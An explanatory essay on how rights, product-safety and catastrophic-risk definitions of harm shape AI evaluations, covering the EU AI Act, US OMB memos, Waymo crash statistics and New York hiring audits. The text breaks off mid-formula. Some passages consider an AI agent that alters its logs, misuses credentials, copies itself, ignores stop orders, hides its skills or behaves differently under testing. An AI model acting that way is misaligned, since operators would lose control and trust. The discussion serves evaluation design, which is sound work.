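# Rights, product safety and catastrophic risk: how the definition of harm decides what AI evaluations measure

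## Three ways to define harm, and the tests each calls for

An AI evaluation is any structured test or assessment of an AI model or system whose result serves as evidence about its behaviour or effects. Examples include an audit of the people a hiring tool rejects, a count of driverless-car crashes, and an exercise in which specialists try to persuade a chatbot to help with a weapon. Some laws now require evaluations, and the largest AI developers have promised in published policies to run others. Nearly all of these laws and policies aim to prevent harm, but they define harm differently, and the definition determines much of what evaluators test and what they accept as proof.

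Most AI rules rely on three definitions of harm. In a rights-based framing, harm is the violation of a legally protected right of a person or group, regardless of the average outcome. In a product-safety framing, harm is injury or damage that a product causes in foreseeable use; regulators judge it by rate and severity and try to reduce it to an acceptable level. In a catastrophic-risk framing, harm is a rare event of very large scale, such as mass casualties or loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system), and the aim is to prevent even one. Laws often combine these definitions. For example, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the tools of product safety law to protect fundamental rights.

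### Where the framings come from

The rights-based framing comes from human rights and anti-discrimination law, which limits what governments, employers and other powerful bodies may do to individuals. Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé (2021) argued for it in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, while the European Commission was still drafting the AI Act. Writing for the digital rights group Access Now, they called rights "non-negotiable" and objected to letting a company weigh its own operational risks against other people's rights, since the company gains by finding the risk low. They also cited the EU's data protection authorities, who had said that people keep their data rights whatever the level of risk. Under this framing, a system's low error rate does not justify the harm to a person whose case it gets wrong.

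Product safety grew out of the regulation of machines, medicines and vehicles, and out of liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for defects. It starts from the fact that useful products injure people, and that banning them all would often harm more people. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, cites a modelling study by the research organisation RAND, which found that deploying driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

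There is also an institutional argument for regulating AI before harm occurs, which Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, collects from other legal scholars before turning to the drawbacks. Lawsuits come after the injury. The victim of an opaque system may never be able to show what caused the harm, and many AI harms are too small and widely spread for anyone to sue over. A regulator who sets requirements in advance can change the design for everybody.

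The catastrophic-risk framing comes from national security and AI safety research. Governments have long tried to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the wrong hands, and a US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, extended that effort to AI. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) recounts that the order told agencies to evaluate how AI might help people develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. AI safety researchers added the worry that AI systems could escape human control. Both concerns involve harms that are hard to manage by learning from experience. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and regulators then changed the rules, but that method fails if society does not recover from the first accident. Commercial incentives also fail, because a company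 can lose no more than it owns, however large the damage.

### Five questions

Turning a definition of harm into a test requires answering five questions. The table gives the usual answers, though individual laws depart from them.

| | Rights-based | Product-safety | Catastrophic-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected? | Each affected person, and groups that the law names | Users and bystanders, taken as a population | Society as a whole |
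| What counts as harm? | Violation of a legal right | Injury or damage in foreseeable use | Mass casualties, loss of control |
| How much is too much? | Any interference without a proportionate justification | A rate or severity above the acceptable level | A single event |
| What evidence counts? | Comparisons between groups, individual files, complaints, impact assessments | Injury rates, laboratory tests, incident reports | Tests of what a model could do, and of what it tends to do |
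| What follows a failed test? | A remedy for the person, or an end to the practice | Redesign, warning or recall | Stronger safeguards, or no release |

An impact assessment, in the fourth row, is a written analysis of whom a system will affect and how, usually made before the system is used. On the last row, Kaminski points out that risk regulation typically does nothing to compensate injured people. A manufacturer can fix the product, satisfy the regulator and owe nothing under those rules to anyone the old version hurt.

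### Proportionality and acceptable risk

The third row, how much is too much, is where lawyers and engineers most often talk past each other.

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A fault that costs its victim €1,000 and affects one user in a hundred has an expected loss of €10 per user, as does a fault that costs €100,000 and affects one user in ten thousand. By this measure the two are equally bad, and designers may accept the remaining risk once they have reduced the total far enough. According to Kaminski, the method is concerned with future harm across populations and favours harms that can be counted. Differences between individuals tend to get "ironed out", and even an immense harm to one person can be outweighed by a large collective benefit.

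Rights reasoning starts from the individual, so a violation is wrong even if it is the only one that year. Most rights can be limited, and European courts use a proportionality test to decide whether a limit is lawful. They ask in turn whether the measure pursues a legitimate aim, whether it can advance that aim, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the burden on the person is proportionate to the gain. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit must also have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no balancing.

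Suppose a welfare office wants an AI model to read every claimant's bank records in search of fraud. The aim is legitimate, and the model may well find fraud. But if checking a small number of suspicious files would find as much, the measure fails at the third step. Measuring the model's accuracy can't change that result, because the measure would fail even if the model never made a mistake.

Hidvegi and colleagues go too far when they write that rights cannot be balanced against companies' interests. Courts do weigh the two, and the Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business. But under a proportionality test, whoever interferes with a right must justify the interference to the person affected, and good results on average are not enough. The AI Act also uses "proportionate" in another sense, which Ebers traces to the treaty principle that EU legislation should burden companies and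 citizens no more than its purpose requires. Proportionality in this sense can protect developers from regulators.

### Has AI law moved from rights to risk?

Kaminski argues that lawmakers in the EU and the US have converged on risk regulation. Her evidence includes the draft AI Act, proposed US federal and state bills, and the voluntary risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. She grants that there are good reasons to use some risk regulation, but objects that lawmakers treat a value-laden choice as a technical one. Regulators who take this approach usually assume that the technology will be used and then try to fix it.

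One of her examples is a program that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted medical costs and treated them as a measure of medical need. Black patients generated lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the program cut the number of Black patients it identified for extra care by more than half. The researchers who found this in 2019 called for a better choice of what to predict. That was sensible and would help future patients, but it gave nothing to the patients the program had already passed over, whose harm was concrete and individual.

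In *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* (*UCLA Law Review*), Leufer and Hidvegi (2024) make the sharper claim that the EU has retreated from rights-based regulation. They contrast the AI Act with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law, which they describe as rights-based, and conclude that the change of approach undermines the Act's protection of human rights. According to the earlier Access Now essay, one way this can happen is that a dangerous system wrongly classified as "low risk" escapes oversight altogether. A related criticism of the finished Act, published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), is that its strongest duties are the ones an inspector can audit, such as technical documentation, registration and conformity assessments.

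Other scholars dispute the story. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, deny that there was ever a rights-based golden age to retreat from. In their view, even the GDPR uses the language of rights as cover for managing systemic risk and keeping institutions stable. Pavlidis, in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, replies to the sceptics that rights have legal effect within the Act, as thresholds and as triggers for procedures. Vargas and De Gregorio observe that European risk regulation has itself shifted from scientific evidence towards constitutional values such as fundamental rights and democracy. Ebers, whose paper acknowledges support from a technology trade association, thinks the Act is not risk-based enough because it fixes its categories in advance, relies little on empirical evidence and never weighs risks against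 benefits.

The critics have a strong case about the instruments. Documentation and conformity assessment are product-safety tools, whatever the preamble promises. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) makes a point that matters more to anyone designing a test than whether the GDPR was ever purely rights-based. Once a law requires an assessment of "risks to fundamental rights", somebody must choose a concept of fairness, a metric, a way of adding up different people's harms and an acceptable level of risk. Those are political choices, and they can go unnoticed once they are built into a calculation.

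### A worked example: 10,000 benefit claims

Suppose a government agency uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, to screen 10,000 benefit claims. The agent wrongly refuses 200 of them, or 2%. It wrongly refuses 120 of the 8,000 claimants from the majority population (1.5%) and 80 of the 2,000 from a minority (4%). The human clerks who did the work before wrongly refused 3% of all claims.

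A product-safety assessor compares the agent's 2% rate of wrongful refusals with the clerks' 3% and sees an improvement. On the same workload, the clerks would have wrongly refused 300 people, 100 more than the agent. The assessor would probably recommend the agent, but would want the agency to keep monitoring.

A rights assessor notices that the agent wrongly refuses minority claimants 2.7 times as often as majority claimants, a gap far too wide to put down to chance in groups of this size. If the clerks had wrongly refused 3% of each group, that would have been 240 majority claimants and 60 minority claimants. Compared with those figures, the agent wrongly refuses half as many majority claimants but a third more minority claimants.

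This example is a small instance of the choice of metric that Orwat and colleagues worry about, because two correct calculations give very different ratios. If we count the people whom the agent did not wrongly refuse, the rates are 96% and 98.5%, a ratio of 0.97, which looks nearly equal. If we count the wrong refusals, the rates are 4% and 1.5%, a ratio of 2.7.

The two assessors also need different evidence. Checking a random 2,000 files would turn up about 40 errors, enough to show that the agent beats the clerks, but about 160 other people would remain wrongly refused without knowing it. The agency owes reasons and a remedy to all 200, so the rights assessor will ask whether refused claimants get an explanation they can understand and whether an appeal reaches a person with the power to reverse the decision, neither of which an error rate measures. But rights reasoning gives limited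 help in choosing between two flawed systems. Going back to the clerks would wrong a hundred more people, and the minority might not be much better off.

A catastrophic-risk assessor would ask whether the agent could alter its own logs, use its passwords to reach other government systems, copy itself to a machine its operators do not control, or carry on after being told to stop. Neither 2% nor 2.7 helps answer these questions. The assessor would ask the same questions about an agent that decided every claim correctly, perhaps with more urgency, since a more capable system might also be better at evading people.

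### What a clean record proves

The benefits agency can count its mistakes because there are plenty of them. What can a tester conclude from seeing none?

Let *p* be the chance of failure in one trial, and suppose the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, look for the *p* at which such a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

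(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The approximation works for *n* above about 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits the formula to Hanley and recommends it to surgeons who report complication rates of zero. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations has shown only that the death rate is probably below 1%.

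In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of reasoning to driverless cars, using a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure from their study as the distance the cars would have to drive without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that they match the benchmark. Test fleets of the time would have needed decades or longer to drive that far, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove safety.

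Waymo has since driven almost exactly that far, mostly while carrying paying passengers. Its 2026 analysis covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Over the full distance, that is about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95%, or roughly 3 crashes compared with 58.

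These are Waymo's figures about its own product, but they rest on crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and outsiders can download the data. The human benchmark involves some judgement, because Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about three-quarters. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

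An outside check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, used about 50 million driverless miles and found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. The size of the benefit depends on the place and on which crashes one counts. Strong evidence supports the claim that these cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where they operate.

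Waymo says its cars have not yet driven enough miles to judge their effect on deaths. By the rule of three, even a record of no deaths over 271.3 million miles would put the upper bound on the rate at 1.11 per 100 million, slightly above the benchmark of ten years ago. The company also does not treat its crash statistics as proof that the cars are safe enough. It makes that case in a separate argument before release, whose goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk". This goal reflects the product-safety framing, which accepts some risk as reasonable.

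### When nobody can wait for the statistics

For loss of control, the rule means that a tester needs three million clean trials to show that an agent's chance of escaping its operators is below one in a million per task. If customers then give the agent ten million tasks a day, the bound still allows ten escapes a day. Lowering the bound to one escape in about three years takes some 30 billion clean trials.

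The rule also assumes that trials are independent and that the test environment resembles real use. Separate operations or car journeys are roughly independent, but a million copies of one model share the same flaws, so their trials are not. The test environment may also differ from real use in the very way that matters. Ebers distinguishes risk, which has statistical probabilities, from uncertainty, which nobody can quantify, and loss of control is closer to uncertainty. The usual response to uncertainty about grave harm is precaution. Kaminski notes that the United States already treats medicines and nuclear reactors this way, keeping them out of general use until their makers show they are safe enough.

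AI evaluators have therefore fallen back on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do when testers push it to its best performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The paper also separates competence (having an ability) from performance (displaying it). This difference leaves every reassuring result open to doubt, because a model that fails a hacking test may lack the skill or may not have shown it. Careful testers give the model good tools and many attempts before they conclude anything.

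If a model cannot evade its operators even with such help, nobody needs to estimate how often it would choose to. One well-designed series of tests can then provide assurance that billions of ordinary trials could not, which is why the leading developers tie their strongest safeguards to capability thresholds. This argument holds only while the model lacks the capability, and a capability test does not measure how likely a capable model is to do harm.

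That takes a propensity evaluation, which tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Methods for measuring propensities are still new. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) adapts item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised exams, in which the chance of success rises with ability. A task may call for some caution, and a system can fail it by being either too reckless or too timid, so the adapted method gives each task a lower and an upper limit for the propensity. The paper tested this on four traits, including risk aversion and the habit of offering opinions beyond one's knowledge, and found that differences in these traits predicted differences in performance between systems of similar ability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026) extends the method to further traits.

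The four original traits do not include a tendency to evade human control, and the rule of three applies again when testing for it. If an agent never evades its operators in 1,000 staged scenarios that give it the chance, its true rate of evasion could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30 times in 10,000 benefit claims that offered the same chance. That bound holds only if the agent behaves the same way when it can tell that it is being tested.

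## Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI in the US government

For about a year, the US government sorted its own uses of AI by whether they could harm people's rights or their safety, and required different tests for each. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) created the two categories in March 2024 in a memo titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10). Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to adopt a set of minimum practices for AI in either category, or stop using it. In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced the memo with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), which has a single category, "high-impact AI", and lacks several practices that M-24-10 had required only for AI that could affect rights.

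### The two categories

Under M-24-10, AI was rights-impacting if its output was a "principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or organisation. The decision or action also had to have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; their equal opportunities, including fair access to education, housing, credit and work; or their access to critical government services. AI was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets such as classified information.

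The rights definition applies only when the AI affects an identifiable person or organisation. The safety definition requires only a potential for harm, and it also covers a machine that acts directly, such as a robot arm. M-24-10 had no separate category for catastrophes. It placed biological and chemical harms under safety, alongside workplace accidents, and required agencies to follow the same practices for both.

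OMB also listed 14 kinds of use that agencies had to presume were safety-impacting and 14 they had to presume were rights-impacting. The first list included the control of dams, nuclear reactors and vehicles. The second included predicting crime, assessing asylum seekers, screening tenants, hiring, and deciding who gets benefits. Medical uses such as diagnosis and flagging patients for treatment were on both lists. A program like the one that passed over Black patients for extra care can both damage someone's health and discriminate against them.

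### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces the rights category to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a white paper that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. The Blueprint set out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told OMB to write binding practices for federal agencies, drawing on the Blueprint where appropriate.

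The wording of M-24-10 is strong evidence that it drew on the Blueprint. The Blueprint applied to systems affecting civil rights, equal opportunities, or access to critical resources and services, and OMB used the same three categories in nearly the same words. M-24-10 also repeats phrases from the Blueprint's passage on testing. Instead of following the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, which lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, OMB chose to name the effects that agencies had to guard against.

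OMB did not adopt all of the Blueprint. The Blueprint covered any system with the potential to "meaningfully impact" people in those three areas, which includes far more systems than those that serve as a principal basis for a decision. It also made the performance of existing human procedures the minimum standard for a new system, a comparison missing from OMB's rule on testing.

### What agencies had to test

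Before using AI in either category, an agency had to complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and expected benefit, its risks, and the quality of its data. The agency also had to test the system in conditions as close as possible to real use. If it could not access a vendor's model or code, it had to query the service and study the outputs, or send the vendor test data and obtain the results. An office that had not helped develop the system then had to review the evidence. Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it and repeat the real-world tests at least once a year.

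The standard for all this was whether the benefits of using the AI would "meaningfully outweigh" the risks. If they did not, the agency was not supposed to use it. This is product-safety reasoning, and OMB applied it to rights-impacting uses as well.

OMB added further duties for rights-impacting AI. Agencies had to check whether a system's accuracy or reliability differed significantly between demographic groups, and whether other data could stand in for a protected characteristic such as race. They had to consult affected communities. When AI led to a decision against someone, such as a refusal of benefits, they had to notify that person and, where practicable, offer a human review and a possible remedy. They also had to let people opt out of the AI and deal with a human instead, unless the AI was used only to detect fraud or investigate crime.

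OMB did not define a "significant" disparity or prescribe a way to measure one, so agencies were free to choose a metric. That choice determined how large the gap looked in the 10,000 benefit claims. New York City's hiring law, by contrast, requires impact ratios, which divide a group's selection rate by the rate for the most-selected group.

### What changed in 2025

The definition of high-impact AI in M-25-21 covers much the same AI uses as the two older definitions combined. The comparison below lists the main practices, though both memos soften several of them with phrases such as "where practicable" and allow an agency's chief AI officer to grant waivers.

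| Minimum practice | Safety-impacting (2024) | Rights-impacting (2024) | High-impact (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing before use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Review by someone outside the project | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the impact assessment |
| Ongoing monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison of performance across demographic groups | No | Yes | No |
| Notice to people negatively affected | No | Yes | No |
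| Human review or appeal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Opt-out in favour of a human | No | Yes | No, except in some pilots |
| Duty to stop non-compliant uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The memo expands one protection by applying appeals to every high-impact use. It also still addresses discrimination. Impact assessments must describe any data about legally protected groups and the possible effects on civil rights, and agencies must monitor for effects that may break civil rights law. But the memo drops the explicit test across groups. It also drops the rule that benefits must outweigh risks, and instead requires a named official to sign to accept the risk.

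The two memos would treat the benefits agent from the worked example differently. The agent makes fewer mistakes than the clerks overall but more of them on minority claims. Under M-24-10, the agency had to compare the agent's performance across groups, which should have exposed the gap. Under M-25-21, it could measure only the overall error rate, report an improvement on the clerks, and discuss civil rights in general terms. Monitoring might reveal the gap later. Refused claimants could still appeal, but the agency no longer has to tell them that AI had a part in the refusal, so few would be likely to contest its use.

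The administration presented the change as removing obstacles. The White House (2025) announcement quoted Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, who blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

Friedler and Selbst find the continuity between the memos more striking than the differences. The definition of AI, the chief AI officers, the public inventories and the duty to stop non-compliant uses all remained after the change of president. But they see two main losses, a move from individual rights towards risk regulation and weaker protection against discrimination. They liken the first to the EU AI Act's single high-risk category and to the wider convergence that Kaminski described. On discrimination, M-24-10 had required agencies to mitigate "harmful bias" even where it was legal, whereas the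 words "bias" and "equity" do not appear in M-25-21.

They admit that some cuts may just be editing, since the new memo is about a third shorter. But they also point to a 2025 executive order in which President Trump rejected disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects. Most discrimination by software, including the benefits agent's, is of this kind. If the government does not regard such effects as unlawful, a duty to prevent "unlawful discrimination" covers little of the discrimination that software causes.

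Friedler co-wrote the Blueprint and contributed to M-24-10 while working in the Biden White House, so a finding that the policy endured reflects well on her work. Still, her comparison holds up when checked against the two texts. The think tank Brookings drew a similar conclusion in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. However, the continuity is mainly in the administrative machinery, and most of what was removed was specific to the rights category.

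### Counting the uses

Agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses and mark the ones that need the minimum practices. In the final count for 2024, they marked about 16% as rights- or safety-impacting. In 2025, they marked 445 of roughly 3,600 uses, or about 12%, as high-impact. Some of the fall comes from the way agencies report, so a looser policy can't explain all of it.

Two totals for 2024 are in circulation. On December 17, 2024, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies, with 227 marked as rights- or safety-impacting. By January 23, 2025, it listed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, with 351 marked. The Department of Justice's 124 marked uses in the January table account for the whole increase in marked uses. They cannot have been in the December count, because Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies' safety- and rights-impacting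 AI* (2025) ranked the Department of Homeland Security, with 34, second to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) at that stage. (Friedler and Selbst, citing the inventory's data file, put the Justice figure at 140.) The marked share in the December count was 13%, so using that count would make the later fall almost disappear.

A change in NASA's reporting distorts the comparison in the other direction. The agency reported 18 AI uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that NASA had not greatly changed its use of AI but had begun to include research and development (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Only one of its uses is high-impact. Without NASA, the marked share fell from 16.6% to about 14%, so the agency's new reporting accounts for more than a third of the drop.

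The share of AI uses marked as rights- or safety-impacting also depends heavily on which agency does the marking. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs marked 145 of its 229 uses, many of them medical devices. The Department of Health and Human Services, which had the most uses of any agency, marked 4 of 271.

Tracking individual tools from one year to the next gives a better idea of the new category's effect. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name. Of the matched uses that agencies had marked as rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024, 85% were classified as high-impact in 2025. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and upgraded eight.

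### The "principal basis" dispute

Agencies can also decide that a use is not high-impact even if it is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. They did so for 110 uses in the 2025 inventory, or one for every four that they marked as high-impact. Many said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, which also explains more than half of the downgrades that Brookings found.

Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analysed the inventories, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Friedler told the same reporter that the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. High-impact AI usually informs a human, and it is hard to tell whether its advice was the principal basis for the human's decision. She thought it was much easier to tell whether the AI played any part in the decision.

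Both definitions in M-24-10 already contained the words "principal basis", so Friedler's objection applies to the earlier policy too. Brookings is therefore only partly right to present the test as the Trump administration's replacement for an older one, under which AI counted if it would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. That phrase came from M-24-10's lists of presumed uses. The list in M-25-21 covers only AI that serves as a principal basis, so a tool that merely influences decisions is no longer presumed to count.

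Agencies can also remove AI uses from the category more easily than before. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could overturn the presumption that a use belonged there, and doing so required a documented risk assessment and a report to OMB within 30 days. Now another official can do it by notifying the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the paperwork on request. Agencies used their discretion under the old rules as well. In *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, the think tank New America reports that Homeland Security first placed 33% of its uses in the category in 2024, then cut that to 20% after downgrading several immigration tools.

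Friedler's alternative would be simpler to apply but would cover a great deal, including the search tool a caseworker uses to find a file. The difficult cases are risk scores that a human formally reviews and nearly always accepts. Under M-25-21, human oversight alone does not remove a use from the category. Agencies could settle such cases by measuring how often their staff overrule the score, but neither memo requires them to do so.

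### What the deadlines produced

The first deadline, in December 2024, had limited effect. *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) reports that 206 of the 227 uses marked as rights-impacting or safety-impacting received extensions of up to a year. OMB replaced the memo four months later, so the rules probably changed for many of these uses before their extensions ended. Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, reported in *AI in Action* (2025) that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of marked uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a way to appeal or opt out.

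Friedler and Selbst read the completed entries and found that their quality was very uneven. The VA uses a model, REACH VET, to identify veterans at risk of suicide. In its entry for the model, the VA warned that clinicians might rely too much on the score and that a biased model could misdirect care, described checks for bias across demographic groups, and disclosed that the model's performance was declining. The Justice Department answered "None" when asked for the key risks of each operating use it had to assess. Those uses included biometric systems and ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector with a well-known record of false alerts.

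M-25-21 gave agencies until April 2026 to document the minimum practices for high-impact uses of AI or end those uses. FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their inventories around that date, adding detail in some cases and in others removing the high-impact label, which also removes the duty to comply. Brookings found that more than 85% of high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about risk. The inventories were due in January, before the deadline, and an agency may have run a test but left the field blank, though the public can't tell whether it did. Neither Brookings nor FedScoop says how many uses agencies shut down.

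### Models outside any decision

Both memos govern how agencies use AI, and they require testing once a particular use affects a decision or action. Both exempt AI used solely for basic or applied research, unless the research aims to develop an application for the agency. They also exclude national security systems and work on general methods for testing AI. These limits suit a policy for managing government offices, but they don't require agencies to test a model's general behaviour. If ten agencies build on the same model, each has to test only its own high-impact use.

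An agency using the benefits agent would have to test how well the agent decides claims. Neither memo specifically requires a test of whether the agent would evade its operators. The nearest provision is a fail-safe to limit significant harm, which M-25-21 requires "when practicable". M-24-10 encouraged agencies buying generative AI to ask for the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour, including deception. M-25-21's advice on buying AI omits that recommendation.

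The gap matters more as general-purpose chatbots spread through the government. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said in April 2026 that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had each given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. A chatbot that drafts emails and summarises documents is not the principal basis for any decision, so an agency can roll it out to its whole staff without carrying out any of the minimum practices.

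## Discrimination tests in New York hiring and Amsterdam welfare

OMB told agencies to look for significant differences between demographic groups but left them to decide what to measure. New York City and Amsterdam each expressed the right not to be discriminated against as a specific number. New York City requires employers to publish a particular ratio for their automated hiring tools, and Amsterdam picked a fairness measure for an algorithm that screened welfare applications.

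### Which hiring tools New York covers

New York's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since July 5, 2023, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. It was the first law in any jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

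The definition is narrower than the name suggests. A tool counts only if it uses machine learning or similar methods and "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the rules of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

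Two employers can therefore use the same product and only one of them needs an audit. The law doesn't cover a company that gives the score the same weight as work experience. The law's threshold is a stricter version of the federal "principal basis" test, and the company itself decides whether the law applies.

### The impact ratio

For a tool that accepts or rejects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8. Auditors must calculate the ratio for both sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and every combination of sex and category, which makes 23 groups.

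The four-fifths rule, a much older federal guideline, also uses a threshold of 0.8. Enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that polices job discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio below the threshold is a reason to investigate, but employers above it may still be discriminating.

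The ratio means little without the number of applicants in each group. Suppose a tool advances 1,000 of 2,000 white applicants and 7 of 20 Native American applicants. The rates are 50% and 35%, so the ratio is 0.70, below the threshold. But if every Native American applicant had the same 50% chance, 7 or fewer of the 20 would advance about 13% of the time. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.80.

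Suppose another tool advances 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women. The ratio is 0.90, well above the 0.80 threshold, but chance would produce a gap that wide less than once in a billion tries. At the men's rate, 500 more women would have advanced. The four-fifths rule passes this tool, which almost certainly favours men, even though it flags the earlier tool on weak evidence.

New York's rules address the small-group problem by letting auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the first example, Native Americans are about 1% of applicants, so the audit could omit them. But because the cut-off is a percentage, an audit of an employer with 100,000 applicants could also omit a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a fairly precise ratio.

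For tools that score candidates, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, even though most employers interview far fewer than half of their applicants. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer then interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

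### What the audit leaves out

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The drafters relied on publicity instead. They expected that job seekers could avoid biased tools and that the risk of a federal investigation would push employers towards fairer ones.

The Local Law 144 audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, disability or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues, citing earlier research, link this omission to industry lobbying. In 2023 the EEOC settled its first algorithmic hiring case, over software that automatically rejected older applicants. The audit would not have tested for this kind of age discrimination.

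The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the tool predicts job performance. A program that picked candidates at random would have impact ratios close to 1 if enough people applied, but it would be useless to the employer. Under federal law, whether a test's unequal effects are justified depends largely on whether it measures something the job requires.

Some of the published audits contain very little information about the tool. When an employer lacks enough real data, the auditor may use "test data", and 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected did so. In some cases the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that contains few or none of its own decisions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors can also exclude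 certain time periods if they disclose it.

Missing demographic data is a more common problem, affecting 83% of the audits. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and a further *x* applicants did not give their details. If all *x* belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between

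*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

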